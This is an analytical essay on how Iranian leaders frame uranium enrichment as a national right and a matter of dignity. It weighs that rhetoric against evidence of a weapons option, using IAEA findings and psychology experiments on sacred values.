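In the late 1990s the political scientist Farideh Farhi studied what Iranians were saying about nuclear weapons and energy. She could not find anyone in the country who would acknowledge that it had a serious nuclear programme, and a prominent reformist joked to her that the only nuclear thing in Iran was civil society. A few newspapers and magazines discussed whether Iran should want a bomb, especially after Pakistan's test in 1998, and most contributors opposed the idea.

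In a chapter of Yaphe's collection *Nuclear Politics in Iran* (2010), Farhi describes what changed, based on the Iranian press and officials' statements between 2002 and 2007. Her account is compatible with Chubin's view that consensus was greatest from 1987 to 2002, because Chubin means consensus among the political elite. A small group can agree on a programme that the public has barely heard of. The government did not discuss its purchases from the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan at home, for example.

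After the disclosures of 2002, Khatami's government had to persuade people quickly. It left the technical explanations to the Atomic Energy Organization, whose officials gave interviews to both conservative and reformist newspapers. In the conservative daily *Kayhan*, an interview with one of the organization's vice-presidents likened the production of uranium gas to heroic operations in the war against Iraq. In *Iran*, then a reformist paper, the nuclear official Ali Akbar Salehi said that European fears of a bomb were genuine. He wanted Iran to offer guarantees against one without giving up its "sovereign national rights". The officials did not present the programme as a defence against Iran's enemies, and repeatedly said that nuclear weapons would make the country less secure.

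Politicians and journalists then debated fairly openly how Iran should respond to foreign pressure. The opposition Freedom Movement was ready to accept the European terms, while others wanted to leave the NPT. There was much less debate about whether Iran needed the programme, because the government announced its decisions on that question after making them.

This openness constrained Khatami's negotiators. When conservatives accused them of bargaining away Iran's sovereignty, they promised that Iran would never permanently give up enrichment. This protected them at home but left them less to offer the Europeans. They also began to attribute decisions to the whole leadership. Foreign Minister Kamal Kharrazi told a heated session of parliament in 2004 that his ministry only carried out policy. Enrichment thus became the position of the state, and any later government that wanted to drop it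 would have had to repudiate the whole leadership as well as its predecessor.

The talks with the EU-3 stalled over whether Iran should make the suspension permanent. In August 2005, while Khatami was still president, Iran's leaders decided to restart uranium conversion unless Europe made an acceptable offer. They announced that the meeting where they made this decision included Khamenei, Khatami, president-elect Ahmadinejad, former president Ali Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, and Mir-Hossein Mousavi, a former prime minister close to the reformists. Iran began restarting conversion that month.

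The debate became narrower and harsher after the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. Nationalism, which had been one part of the government's case, became nearly all of it. Hard-liners called support for a temporary suspension "meekness".

Farhi attributes this hardening mainly to the failure of the talks, which discredited the people who had argued for them. Vaez and Sadjadpour put more weight on the balance of power. Iran could be defiant because American forces were in trouble in Iraq and the price of oil was rising. The two explanations are compatible, and neither makes Ahmadinejad's election the turning point. Farhi has better evidence for what politicians and newspapers said than for what the public believed, and she acknowledges that the evidence about public opinion was mostly anecdotal.

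### What the cause consists of

Officials usually connect enrichment with independence, equal treatment, scientific progress or resistance, and often with several of these at once.

The argument from independence draws on the revolution's promise to free Iran from foreign control and on the history of cancelled contracts. Ali Larijani, who became chief nuclear negotiator in 2005, warned that other countries might stop supplying fuel and said that Iran should be able to make its own "as a manifestation of our national dignity and independence". But Chubin notes that Iran may not have enough uranium ore for the industry it plans, in which case it would have to import ore instead of fuel.

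Politicians who complain of unequal treatment tend to choose different examples from the lawyers. The Stimson Center article reports a 2006 interview in which Larijani asked why Americans who cared about the NPT were working with India, which had already built nuclear weapons. Others mention Israel and Pakistan. Bahman Baktiari, in another chapter of *Nuclear Politics in Iran*, observes that Iran's diplomats had to be careful with this argument, because Iran had joined the treaty and accepted its rules, while India, Israel and Pakistan never did. The complaint still has some force as a point about fairness, because Iran joined the treaty and faced sanctions, while India stayed out, built the bomb and was offered nuclear trade.

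Presenting enrichment as scientific progress made it harder to criticise, since few politicians want to oppose science. In May 2007 Ahmadinejad claimed that Iran's enemies had wanted to close university departments and even physics and mathematics classes. He was exaggerating, but Farhi thinks American policy made the claim more believable, because the Bush administration had said that Iran must not acquire even the knowledge needed to enrich. The technology was not very new, since Iran's first centrifuges followed a 1970s Dutch design that Khan had stolen. Iranian engineers still had to copy the parts and get the machines to work, which is a real achievement. The historian Ali Ansari told Wintour that the programme is nonetheless a dated symbol of modernity, and that Iran has a large alternative energy source in sunlight.

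The appeal to resistance differs from those to independence and equality because Iranian leaders can treat foreign opposition as evidence for it. In April 2009 Khamenei said that the hostility of the "arrogant powers" showed the importance of Iran's nuclear achievements. Politicians also invoke Imam Hossein, a grandson of the Prophet Muhammad, who died in the seventh century after refusing allegiance to a ruler he considered unjust. Other governments could answer concerns about independence with a reliable supply of fuel, or complaints of inequality with common rules. It is much harder to see what they could offer a government that values holding out against them. Threats confirm what it says about their motives, and rewards can look like bribes. In its 2005 note to the IAEA, Iran called offers of incentives "demeaning".

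Dignity covers all of these ideas. Baktiari says that Iranian leaders have used the Persian word for it, *sherafat*, to mean sovereignty, territorial integrity and the freedom to develop. Its opposite is humiliation, and the standard example for Iranians is the 1828 Treaty of Turkmenchai, in which Iran gave up territory to Russia and granted Russian subjects special legal privileges. Iranian diplomats have called the suspension of nuclear research "a scientific Turkmenchai".

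### The comparison with oil

Ahmadinejad and other officials often presented the nuclear dispute as the same struggle as Iran's earlier fight to control its oil. In 1951 Iran, led by Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh, nationalised an oil industry that a British company had run for decades. Britain organised a boycott, and in 1953 British and American intelligence agencies helped to overthrow Mossadegh.

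In both the oil and nuclear disputes, Iran claimed control over its own energy, and powerful states responded with economic pressure. Foreign governments also plotted to remove Mossadegh in 1953. A politician who invokes him can therefore make compromise sound like siding with the people who removed him.

The economics of oil nationalisation and enrichment are nearly opposite, however. Oil was Iran's main source of wealth and nationalisation promised the country a larger share of it, whereas enrichment has brought in little and cost a great deal through sanctions. The legal disputes also differ, since Mossadegh cancelled a company's concession, while the nuclear dispute is partly about whether Iran kept its commitments to international inspectors. To make the comparison, the clerical establishment also has to overlook that Mossadegh was a secular nationalist whom Khomeini disliked.

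### Ceremonies and slogans

On 9 April 2006 Ahmadinejad's government announced that Iran had enriched uranium and made the date an annual National Nuclear Technology Day. Officials use the occasion to announce progress. *Timeline Of The Iranian Nuclear Dispute* records that on the first anniversary they said Iran was ready to enrich on an industrial scale. In 2009 Ahmadinejad opened a fuel-manufacturing plant near Isfahan, and the head of the Atomic Energy Organization reported that Iran had 7,000 centrifuges, 1,000 more than in February. A year later officials displayed a model of a third-generation centrifuge. Rouhani continued the custom after the 2015 deal.

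The date gives every government a yearly reason to have something new to show. It also makes a pause in the programme conspicuous.

For the rest of the year there were stamps, banknotes and medals, and organised chants about nuclear rights at Ahmadinejad's rallies. Farhi took one slogan, "Atomic energy is our assured right", as the title of her chapter. She also records a joke in which the government names the date as the national fruit because it gives energy and has a nucleus, which suggests that some people knew the slogans but didn't take them entirely seriously.

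### How the leaders have put it

Khatami sometimes used language as strong as his conservative successors did. In September 2004 he said that Imam Hossein had taught Iranians "to safeguard our dignity and freedom", and he described nuclear technology as a natural and legitimate right. Before the 2005 election, one observer thought he was less willing than the conservatives to compromise on the programme.

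Ahmadinejad was more accusatory. "At what point has scientific progress become a crime?" he asked *Der Spiegel* in 2006. He also compared the programme to a train without brakes. Conservative newspapers criticised him for such remarks. After he called a UN resolution a piece of torn paper, *Jomhouri-ye Eslami* complained in January 2007 that his tone was aggressive and stubborn.

Rouhani appealed to dignity to argue for a deal. In an article for *The Washington Post* in September 2013, he wrote that mastering the fuel cycle was partly about "who Iranians are as a nation". Zarif, by then foreign minister, released a video in English that November in which he asked of dignity and respect, "Are they negotiable?" Both men were suggesting to foreigners that an agreement was possible if it let Iran keep its self-respect. But they were firm on enrichment itself. By the time of the 2015 deal, Wintour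 reports, Zarif was calling enrichment on Iranian soil an absolute right and Rouhani a red line.

Ebrahim Raisi, a conservative, was president from 2021 until his death in 2024. At his inauguration in August 2021, he said that pressure and sanctions would not make Iran give up its legal rights, but he also promised to support diplomacy that would lift the sanctions. Pezeshkian has been blunter about the alternative to negotiating. In August 2025, two months after the Israeli and American attacks, he asked opponents of negotiation, "Do you want to fight?" and warned them that whatever Iran repaired would be struck again.

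Araghchi, his foreign minister, has put more emphasis on sacrifice, treating Iran's losses over the programme as a reason to continue it. In July 2025 he wrote that Iranians had built the programme "with blood, sweat, and tears". When *The Guardian* asked him that November how the benefits could justify the cost, he mentioned sovereign rights, medical uses and the blood of assassinated scientists.

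### Agreement on the right, disagreement about the price

Mohebali's doctoral thesis, *Identity and Legitimacy* (2017), concludes that every Iranian faction accepts the country's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and a fuel cycle. The thesis relies mainly on interviews with members of the elite and on leaders' statements, so its best evidence is of what politicians were willing to say. Politicians have disagreed widely about how much Iran should give up for the right and when it should compromise.

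An early example was Larijani, who, according to Chubin, used the issue against a rival faction by accusing the reformists of giving up the "pearl" of enrichment for "candy". Some of the negotiators thought that what Iran would get in return was worth having. One of them, Hossein Mousavian, said in an interview translated by MEMRI that Iran should welcome a European offer to support its power plants and guarantee their fuel.

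Abbas Abdi, a reformist editorial writer, made a more fundamental criticism in early 2006, when Iran's case was going to the Security Council. He thought Iran's rights mattered less than whether it had the power to exercise them without wrecking its economy or inviting an attack. If it did, Abdi wrote, it should go ahead, and could even build nuclear weapons. Otherwise it should back down before the terms got worse. He was partly right, since the economic damage and the attacks both came. But the 2015 deal allowed enrichment in Iran, which the EU-3 had refused ten years earlier, so holding out had improved the terms for a while.

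In September 2006 two veterans of the war with Iraq continued the dispute by arguing about that war. Rezaei, who had commanded the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's ideological army, said that Iran had missed opportunities in the 1980s by turning to politics instead of building on its military successes. He thought the negotiators with Europe had repeated the mistake. Rafsanjani, who had been in charge of the war effort, replied by publishing a secret letter in which Khomeini explained that he had accepted a ceasefire in 1988 because of reports that the economy was weak and recruits were hard to find. The letter was a clever choice because nobody could easily accuse Khomeini of lacking revolutionary principle. Rafsanjani was appealing to *maslahat*, the principle that the interest of the system can justify giving way.

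Khamenei settled the matter the following month in a speech to officials. He said the suspension had been the kind of tactical retreat a commander orders, rather than flight. It had been right at the time, he said, but Iran had now tried suspension and would insist on its rights. The speech protected Khatami's negotiators from a charge of treason but ruled out continuing their policy.

In the 2009 presidential campaign the candidates competed to defend the programme. Mousavi, the main reformist challenger, told the *Financial Times* in April that "no one in Iran would accept suspension", as Abdo reported that month. Accounts differ on how the challengers criticised Ahmadinejad's nuclear policy. Chubin writes that all three attacked it as provocative and costly, and that one of them, Rezaei, proposed an international consortium. Baktiari says they criticised Ahmadinejad for being too willing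 to compromise on enrichment. A candidate could have made both complaints, and both would have appealed to voters who disliked Ahmadinejad.

The reaction to the proposed fuel swap that autumn suggests such opportunism was common. Iran would have sent its low-enriched uranium abroad and received fuel enriched to 20% for the Tehran research reactor. Ahmadinejad agreed, but prominent conservatives then criticised the deal, and so did leaders of the Green Movement, which had formed to protest against his disputed re-election. Chubin believes many of them mainly wanted to deny Ahmadinejad the credit for easing tensions. Iran withdrew and later made its own 20% fuel.

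If Chubin is right, some of the politicians who attacked the swap would have accepted it from a president they liked. This suggests that Iran's position did not simply reflect deep national feeling. The feeling may have been genuine, but it also gave every faction an easy way to embarrass whoever was negotiating, and the factions took turns using it.

### Dissent and censorship

The sharpest break with the official position came after the war of June 2025. On 17 August the Reform Front, a coalition of 27 reformist groups, urged the government to declare itself ready to suspend enrichment voluntarily and accept full IAEA monitoring in exchange for the lifting of sanctions. Iran International's *Moderates tell Tehran to offer enrichment halt for sanctions relief* summarises the statement, which also called for direct talks with the United States, the release of political prisoners and the military's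 withdrawal from politics. Iran International is an exile broadcaster hostile to the Islamic Republic, but it also reported the attacks on the proposal. *Kayhan* said the Front's statements served Israel and Western governments, and the Fars news agency, which has ties to the Revolutionary Guards, called the document a "charter of submission to foreign enemies".

Under the proposal, Iran would voluntarily stop enriching uranium, as it had in 2003, but could still claim the right to enrich. Its circumstances were much worse than in 2003. Qassem Mohebali, a former foreign ministry official, recommended the same course that month.

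Other critics have questioned the cause itself. Mehdi Karroubi, a former speaker of parliament and a leader of the Green Movement, said in August 2025 that the system's policies, including the nuclear programme, had brought Iran to "the edge of the abyss". Ansari, a critic outside the country, objects to calling enrichment a national right when the government pursues it at the expense of rights that would do Iranians more good, such as the right to better schools and hospitals.

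Such criticism has been rare inside Iran, partly because the government restricts it. Farhi, citing an American newspaper, reports that in 2007 the Supreme National Security Council sent news organisations a three-page letter listing forbidden subjects, including the effects of sanctions on daily life and on Iranian banks. Vaez and Sadjadpour (2013) argue in *Iran's Nuclear Odyssey* that press restrictions prevented a much-needed debate about whether the programme was worth its costs. The Guardian Council also vets presidential candidates, so election rivals who agree about enrichment have already passed its political screening.

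Censorship probably explains only part of the consensus. Farhi found a lively debate about negotiations before 2006, and she thinks the failure of the talks also narrowed it. The restrictions seem to have had the most effect on what people knew about the program's harms. Readers could learn a lot about centrifuges and were often told that they were a national right, but newspapers were under orders not to report how sanctions were affecting the country. Agreement reached in this way is weak evidence of what Iranians would choose if they could discuss those harms freely.

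The limits apply even to people in high office. In August 2025 Saeed Jalili, a hard-line member of the Supreme National Security Council, likened advocates of talks with Washington to worshippers of the golden calf. A newspaper linked to the Revolutionary Guards warned that airing such disputes was harmful. After President Pezeshkian asked his opponents whether they wanted to fight, a senior political officer of the Guards praised his honesty but advised him to keep to approved remarks.

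## Is the language of right and dignity a cover for a weapons option?

Iran's critics often say that its leaders talk about rights and dignity because they want to stay close to a bomb and cannot admit it. At least two other explanations are plausible, and each implies that Iran would behave differently.

Iran's leaders may mean what they say about right and dignity. If so, they should care most about getting other governments to accept enrichment in Iran. They should have little reason to hide anything once foreigners stop obstructing them, and no special interest in uranium enriched beyond what their reactors can use.

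If Iran uses the language of right and dignity to keep a weapons option open, one would expect it to hide sites and past research and to stockpile more enriched uranium than its civilian program needs. One would also expect it to bargain over quantities and dates but keep its centrifuges and engineers.

Alternatively, politicians may have adopted the language of right and dignity because it was useful, then found they could not drop it. If so, we would expect some leaders to want a compromise and their rivals to stop them, as happened with the 2009 fuel swap. We would also expect Iran to keep enriching after the programme stopped making sense as energy policy or as defence.

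### The secret plant at Natanz

Iran was building the Natanz plant in secret when exiles exposed it in 2002. Iranian officials say that Iran did not yet have to declare the plant. Under the older reporting rule, which the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes, a state normally had to declare a plant no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and Natanz had not received any. The officials also say that American pressure had already driven away some suppliers, and that announcing the plant could have driven away the rest.

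The legal defence of Iran's secrecy applies to the building but not to the work that led to it. In 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at a Tehran workshop without telling inspectors, which was a breach under any version of the rules. The practical defence is stronger, because the United States sits on the IAEA's board and would soon have heard of anything Iran declared. Iran might therefore have kept quiet even if it only wanted reactor fuel, though a government that wanted a bomb would also have done so.

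Iran disclosed Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, in September 2009, days before Western leaders announced that they had found it. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to enrich uranium for roughly one bomb a year. Iran said it chose the mountain to protect the plant from air attack. That explanation is more convincing now than it was in 2009, although a weapons plant would need the same protection.

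### Weapons research before 2004

Iran's denials are weakest on weapons research. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) reviews twelve areas of suspected work and concludes that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suited to coordinating research relevant to a nuclear explosive. According to information the agency held, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh led a project called the AMAD Plan, which Iran halted in late 2003, cleaning or disposing of equipment and workplaces so that little would reveal their purpose. Iran denied that the plan had existed but confirmed much of what the agency had learned about the organisations involved.

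Iran offered innocent explanations for many of the items, but some were unconvincing. It said it had developed fast, precise detonators to prevent accidents with ordinary explosives, and gave the agency a list of five accidents. Those accidents did not fit the dates of the detonator programme and had nothing to do with it. A second list of six was better, but at least one of those accidents did not appear to involve a detonator.

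The agency suspected that a large cylinder in a building at the Parchin military complex had been a chamber for explosives tests. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. In 2015 the agency analysed samples from the building and found no trace of such chemicals. The cylinder was not there either, but since 2012 Iran had altered the building and demolished five structures nearby.

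Other findings favour Iran. The detonators have civilian uses. The IAEA found no hidden fuel cycle beyond what Iran had belatedly declared. It concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive on computers, partly between 2005 and 2009, but called the calculations incomplete and fragmented. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, told its board that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies. Newshub's *Iran did work relevant for nuclear bomb* (2015) quotes the report as finding "no credible indications" of such activities after 2009.

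The board then closed the file without withdrawing the findings. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, accuses the drafters of a new resolution of "selective amnesia" for ignoring the closure. The Wisconsin Project's *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work* objects that the agency merely repeated its 2011 evidence on most of the twelve issues, because Iran had disclosed so little. Documents that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 describe a plan for five warheads, but Iran calls the documents fabricated.

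Rafsanjani came close to confirming the suspicion in an interview with an Iranian magazine in October 2015. He said that during the war with Iraq, Iran's leaders had wanted to be able to pursue nuclear weapons if a threat required it, but that they never did.

Given this evidence, it seems very likely that some part of the Iranian state wanted a weapons option at some point. The weapons research is weaker evidence that the language of rights was a cover. Khatami's officials began to claim enrichment as a right in public shortly before the organised weapons work ended, and some of them may have known little about that work. A government that shuts down its bomb project but keeps its centrifuges may be keeping the option of a weapon open, or it may have given up on the bomb and still want the fuel.

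### The ruling against nuclear weapons

Iranian officials often answer the suspicion that they want a weapons option by citing a fatwa, or religious ruling, in which Ali Khamenei declared nuclear weapons forbidden. Goldberg (2026), in *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?*, dates it to the early 2000s. In August 2005 Iran told an emergency IAEA meeting that Islam prohibited producing, stockpiling and using such weapons. Press TV's *Imam Khamenei's historic fatwa against nuclear weapons through lens of civilization-building jurisprudence* (2026) traces the ruling to Quranic principles of justice and humanity. Critics dispute the ruling's scope. Isfahani (2026), in *Iran’s ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, argues that Khamenei banned only the use of weapons of mass destruction, and that Iran falsely presented this as a ban on the bomb itself.

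The ruling became public at about the time the organised research stopped in 2003, so Khamenei may have ended the research out of conviction. But American troops also invaded Iraq that year, and inspectors began asking about Natanz. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure.

Officials described the ban as conditional even before Khamenei's death. Larijani warned in April 2025 that an American or Israeli attack could force Iran to build a weapon despite the ban. Such attacks followed, and Iranians now argue about the ban openly. Sharifi, in *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb*, thinks that Khamenei's death has weakened the taboo, though it may not have cancelled the ruling. According to Tasnim's *Revising Iran’s Defense Doctrine Inevitable* (2026), the Assembly of Experts, the clerical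 body that chooses the Supreme Leader, urged the country in November 2026 to consider leaving the NPT. Ten days later a senior general, Mohammad Jafar Asadi, said that religious rulings on making nuclear bombs could change with circumstances, though only qualified jurists could decide.

The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons*, which summarises reporting by *The New York Times*, lists Pezeshkian and Rouhani among those who still back a peaceful nuclear doctrine. Rezaei said at the end of October that the leaders had made "no new decision".

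The ban probably did constrain people, at least politically, because nobody would need to argue for lifting it if it had been pure fiction. But many in the elite now treat it as a policy they can change when the danger grows, which is the flexibility a hedging government would need.

### Making fuel that Russia already sells

The Russian fuel at Bushehr is enriched to 4.5%, according to the Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The reactor needs about 150,000 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment a year, which would cost Iran $30 million at $200 per SWU, a high price by historical standards. Iran's own enrichment plants, which were too small to supply even Bushehr, are hard to justify as a way to save money. They would not make Bushehr independent either, because its fuel assemblies follow a Russian design that Iran would have to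 license or copy.

Iran defends the expense of enrichment as insurance, citing the fuel contracts that foreign suppliers broke after 1979. It can also point to the 2009 fuel swap, which fell through and left Iran to make its own 20% enriched fuel for the Tehran research reactor. Buying several years' worth of Russian fuel in advance and storing it would be cheaper insurance. This would protect Iran against a temporary interruption, but not a permanent cut-off.

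The poor economics of Iran's enrichment program do not prove that it has a military purpose. Brazil and Japan also have enrichment plants that would be hard to justify on cost alone, and governments often spend heavily on prestige. The expense is evidence against the claim that Iran enriches uranium to get cheap electricity, but it does little to show whether the motive is national pride or keeping a weapons option, because a government might pay for either.

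### Accepting limits in 2015

In the 2015 deal, Iran agreed to cap enrichment at 3.67%, run far fewer centrifuges and give up most of its enriched uranium. American officials estimated that it would then need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months. Iranian officials ask why a country that wanted a bomb would agree to these limits, and to inspections that Najafi describes as the most extensive in the world.

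This is a good argument against the idea that Iran was rushing to build a weapon, but it works less well against the idea that Iran was hedging. The deal's main limits on enrichment were due to expire after 10 to 15 years, and Iran kept its engineers and some centrifuge research. A hedging government could sensibly give up part of its head start in exchange for relief from sanctions. A government that wanted recognition would also have liked the deal, because it allowed enrichment in Iran. So would politicians who could no longer back down in public, since they could present it at home as a victory for Iran's right to enrich.

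### Uranium enriched to 60%

The 60% enriched uranium is the hardest part of the programme to explain as civilian. According to the IAEA, Iran is the only NPT party without nuclear weapons to have produced and accumulated it.

Iranian officials have mentioned medical isotopes and ship propulsion as uses for highly enriched uranium. Reactors can make isotopes for hospital scans by irradiating small targets of this uranium, and in 2022 Iran made such targets from about 2 kg of its 60% enriched material. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of that material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency says the Tehran facility for extracting the isotopes is not currently processing any uranium targets. Tehran's research reactor does not need 60% fuel, and Iran has no nuclear-powered ships.

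Officials have also described enrichment to 60% as an answer to foreign pressure, and the timing supports them. Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, and within days parliament ordered enrichment to 20%, over Rouhani's objections. In April 2021 an explosion damaged Natanz, and Iran began enriching to 60% that same week. On this account, Iran built the stockpile to trade it away later. That is plausible, but the material was useful in bargaining because it shortened the path to a bomb, so it gave Iran a weapons option whether or not its leaders meant to build one.

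Iran then kept enriching uranium to 60% for four years, though it could have reached 90% within weeks. The Jerusalem Post cites analysts who think Khamenei hoped that ambiguity would deter an attack without his building a bomb. One analyst, Mohammad Ali Shabani, says Iranians "paid for a bomb they didn't have". Hedging explains the size of the stockpile and the decision to stop short of 90% better than a sincere belief in a right to enrich does. But parliament's law, which bound a president who opposed it, also looks like the result of politicians competing to take the hardest line.

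### What inspectors no longer know

The agency's last figures are estimates for 13 June 2025, the day Israel's attack began.

| Enriched uranium | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gas, up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Gas, up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Gas, up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Gas, up to 60% | 440.9 kg |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 kg |
| Total | 9,874.9 kg |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the agency and Western powers believe most of it survived the bombing, and that it would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors have been unable to check because the agency has had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025. Since the attacks of February 2026, they have visited only Bushehr, most recently in September.

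The agency therefore cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. It also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because in February 2021 it lost access to the workshops that make them. Iranian officials say enrichment has stopped because of the damage, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, but the agency cannot confirm this. Inspectors have never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025, the day before they were due to visit. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

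Najafi says that safe access is "materially impossible" during a war, and that the agency itself withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons. In November 2026 Iran said it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on the programme, and asked the agency to protect confidential data. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Najafi replied that they were reversing cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

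Iran's argument is persuasive for tunnels that may be bombed again, but the agency has also asked for a written report on the damaged sites and their uranium. That would require no visit, though it might reveal where the uranium is. Thirteen declared facilities also survived the June 2025 attacks undamaged. Najafi says that Iran never suspended its obligations, but on 2 July 2025 Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

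Najafi also points out that the agency has never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of material. This argument was stronger while inspectors could account for Iran's declared uranium, but it is much weaker now. On 12 June 2025 the board found that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted, and inspectors have seen far less since then.

### Telling the explanations apart

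A state that wants respect and a state that wants a weapons option would both insist on the same centrifuges, so the insistence reveals little about which one Iran is. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if hedging) / P(evidence if sincere)

Suppose, for illustration, that a hedging government would insist on enriching at home 99% of the time and a sincere one 95% of the time. Someone who began with even odds would, after hearing Iran insist, end at 1.04 to 1 in favour of hedging. Hearing Iran insist again would add almost nothing, because Iran would be following the same policy. The 60% stockpile is more informative. If a hedging government were four times as likely as a sincere one to build such a stockpile, even odds would become 4 to 1 in favour of hedging.

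The explanations can also be true at the same time. A general may want a weapons option while a diplomat wants equal treatment, and both would support the same enrichment plant.

A better test would be whether Iran accepts a step that a government seeking respect could easily take but that would set back one seeking a weapons option. Diluting the 60% enriched uranium inside Iran would be such a step, since Iran would keep its claimed right and lose mainly its head start toward a bomb. Accepting a shared plant on Iranian soil would also be evidence against a weapons motive, provided that foreign staff worked there and inspectors could move freely. Iran would still have enrichment at home, but a secret dash for a bomb would be difficult. The test is imperfect because Iran could later expel the foreign staff and keep the machines.

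Accepting a shared enrichment plant abroad would be strong evidence that Iran was not trying to keep a weapons option open. Refusing would reveal much less. A government that wanted the option would refuse because the centrifuges would be out of its reach, but a proud or distrustful government would also refuse, because they would be on foreign soil.

If Iran's leaders mainly fear their domestic rivals, what they say in private should differ from what they say in public. In confidential talks, they might agree to halt enrichment and ask for wording that disguised the halt, then back out when the terms leaked. Foreign negotiators could test this by offering the same limits under a name that Iranian politicians could defend at home.

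Before June 2025, openness to inspection was one of the better tests of whether a government wanted a weapons option, because a government with only civilian plans had less reason to keep inspectors out. Now even a government with no interest in a bomb might hide its uranium from countries that have attacked its nuclear sites two years in a row.

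## Do ordinary Iranians regard enrichment as a right they would not trade?

Mousavi said in 2009 that no one in Iran would accept a suspension of enrichment. Many Iranians tell pollsters that they oppose giving it up, but a person can reject one offer and still accept a better one. Psychologists use the term sacred value for something a person refuses to trade for any benefit, however large. Opinion polls seldom measure this kind of refusal. Experiments published in 2009 and 2010 were designed to measure it, but they concerned Iran's nuclear programme as a whole and never mentioned enrichment.

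### Eight people who would not trade

Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009), in *Emerging sacred values*, surveyed 75 Iranians online and in English. Participants passed the link on to people they knew, and almost all had a university degree. The researchers asked how they would feel about Iran giving up its nuclear programme, and offered four answers from a test that the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca had devised:

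- 23% thought it definitely needed to happen.
- 15% did not object.
- 52% would accept it only if the benefits were great enough.
- 11%, or eight people, said it should not happen however great the benefits.

The researchers classed those eight as holding a sacred value. Each participant then read one of two imaginary deals. In both, Iran gave up its nuclear programme and the United States drastically cut its military aid to Israel. In one, the European Union also paid Iran $40 billion. Because the subject was politically sensitive, the researchers asked participants to predict how the Iranian people would react rather than give their own reactions.

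The extra $40 billion made no difference to the predictions of the 67 people without a sacred value. The eight with a sacred value predicted more anger and less approval when the deal included the money. This is a backfire effect, in which adding a material reward or threat to a compromise reduces support for it. An economist would expect the money to make the deal more popular, or at worst to make no difference. Some of the same researchers had earlier found a backfire effect among Israelis and Palestinians who regarded issues such as Jerusalem as sacred.

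Eight people, split between two versions of a deal, are far too few to show how large the effect is. The reported difference in predicted anger, 4.65 standard deviations, is implausibly large. Dehghani and colleagues defended the result by noting that a small sample produces a significant result only when the effect is large. They are right, but for the same reason, significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the effect. The most useful number in the study may be the 52% who would trade the programme away for enough in return.

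### The larger experiments of 2010

A year later, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) reported two experiments, this time in Persian, with participants recruited through Iranian email lists and advertisements on Iranian websites. In the first, 1,418 people answered questions about Iran's programme for developing nuclear energy. In the second, 579 people answered the same questions about a programme for developing nuclear weapons.

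Participants took the four-option test and then read one of three deals. In all of them, Iran gave up the programme and surrendered its facilities to the United Nations, and Israel did the same. The first deal included nothing else. The second added $40 billion for Iran from the UN, and the third added a UN threat of more sanctions if Iran refused. Participants rated on six-point scales how much they would approve of the deal, how angry it would make the Iranian people, and whether it was meant to mislead them.

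In the energy experiment, 14% of participants (193 people) held a sacred value. They reacted similarly to the money and the threat, so the researchers pooled those two deals and compared them with the plain one. People with a sacred value approved less of a deal with money or a threat, and predicted more anger. Everyone else rated the three deals about equally. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for suspicion that the deal was misleading.

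In the weapons experiment, 13% of participants (75 people) held a sacred value. They disliked the deals too, but adding money or a threat made no significant difference. Participants in the energy experiment were more inclined to say that the technology had national value, was a religious duty, and was necessary for others to respect Iran. Dehghani and colleagues noted that this fits the rhetoric of the government, which had praised nuclear energy for years and called the use of nuclear weapons forbidden.

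### How well the backfire effect holds up

The result for approval is weak. Its p-value was 0.041, meaning that if money and threats had no effect, chance would produce a drop at least this large about 4% of the time. But this was a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction the researchers expected. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05, though the researchers had reason to expect a drop, since they had seen one in 2009. The result for anger is stronger, with a p-value of 0.013, but it measures how angry participants thought other Iranians would be.

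The effect also shrank. The published statistics for anger imply a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is still noticeable but less than a tenth of the 2009 figure and much easier to believe.

The claim that incentives backfire for energy but not for weapons has less support than either of these. An effect can be significant in one experiment and not in another even when its true size is the same in both, so the two effects should be compared directly. When Dehghani and colleagues did this, the difference was not significant for anger (p = 0.07) and far from significant for approval (p = 0.55). The weapons experiment also had far fewer people with a sacred value. If the effect on anger had been as large for weapons as for energy, an experiment with 75 such people would have detected it only about a third of the time.

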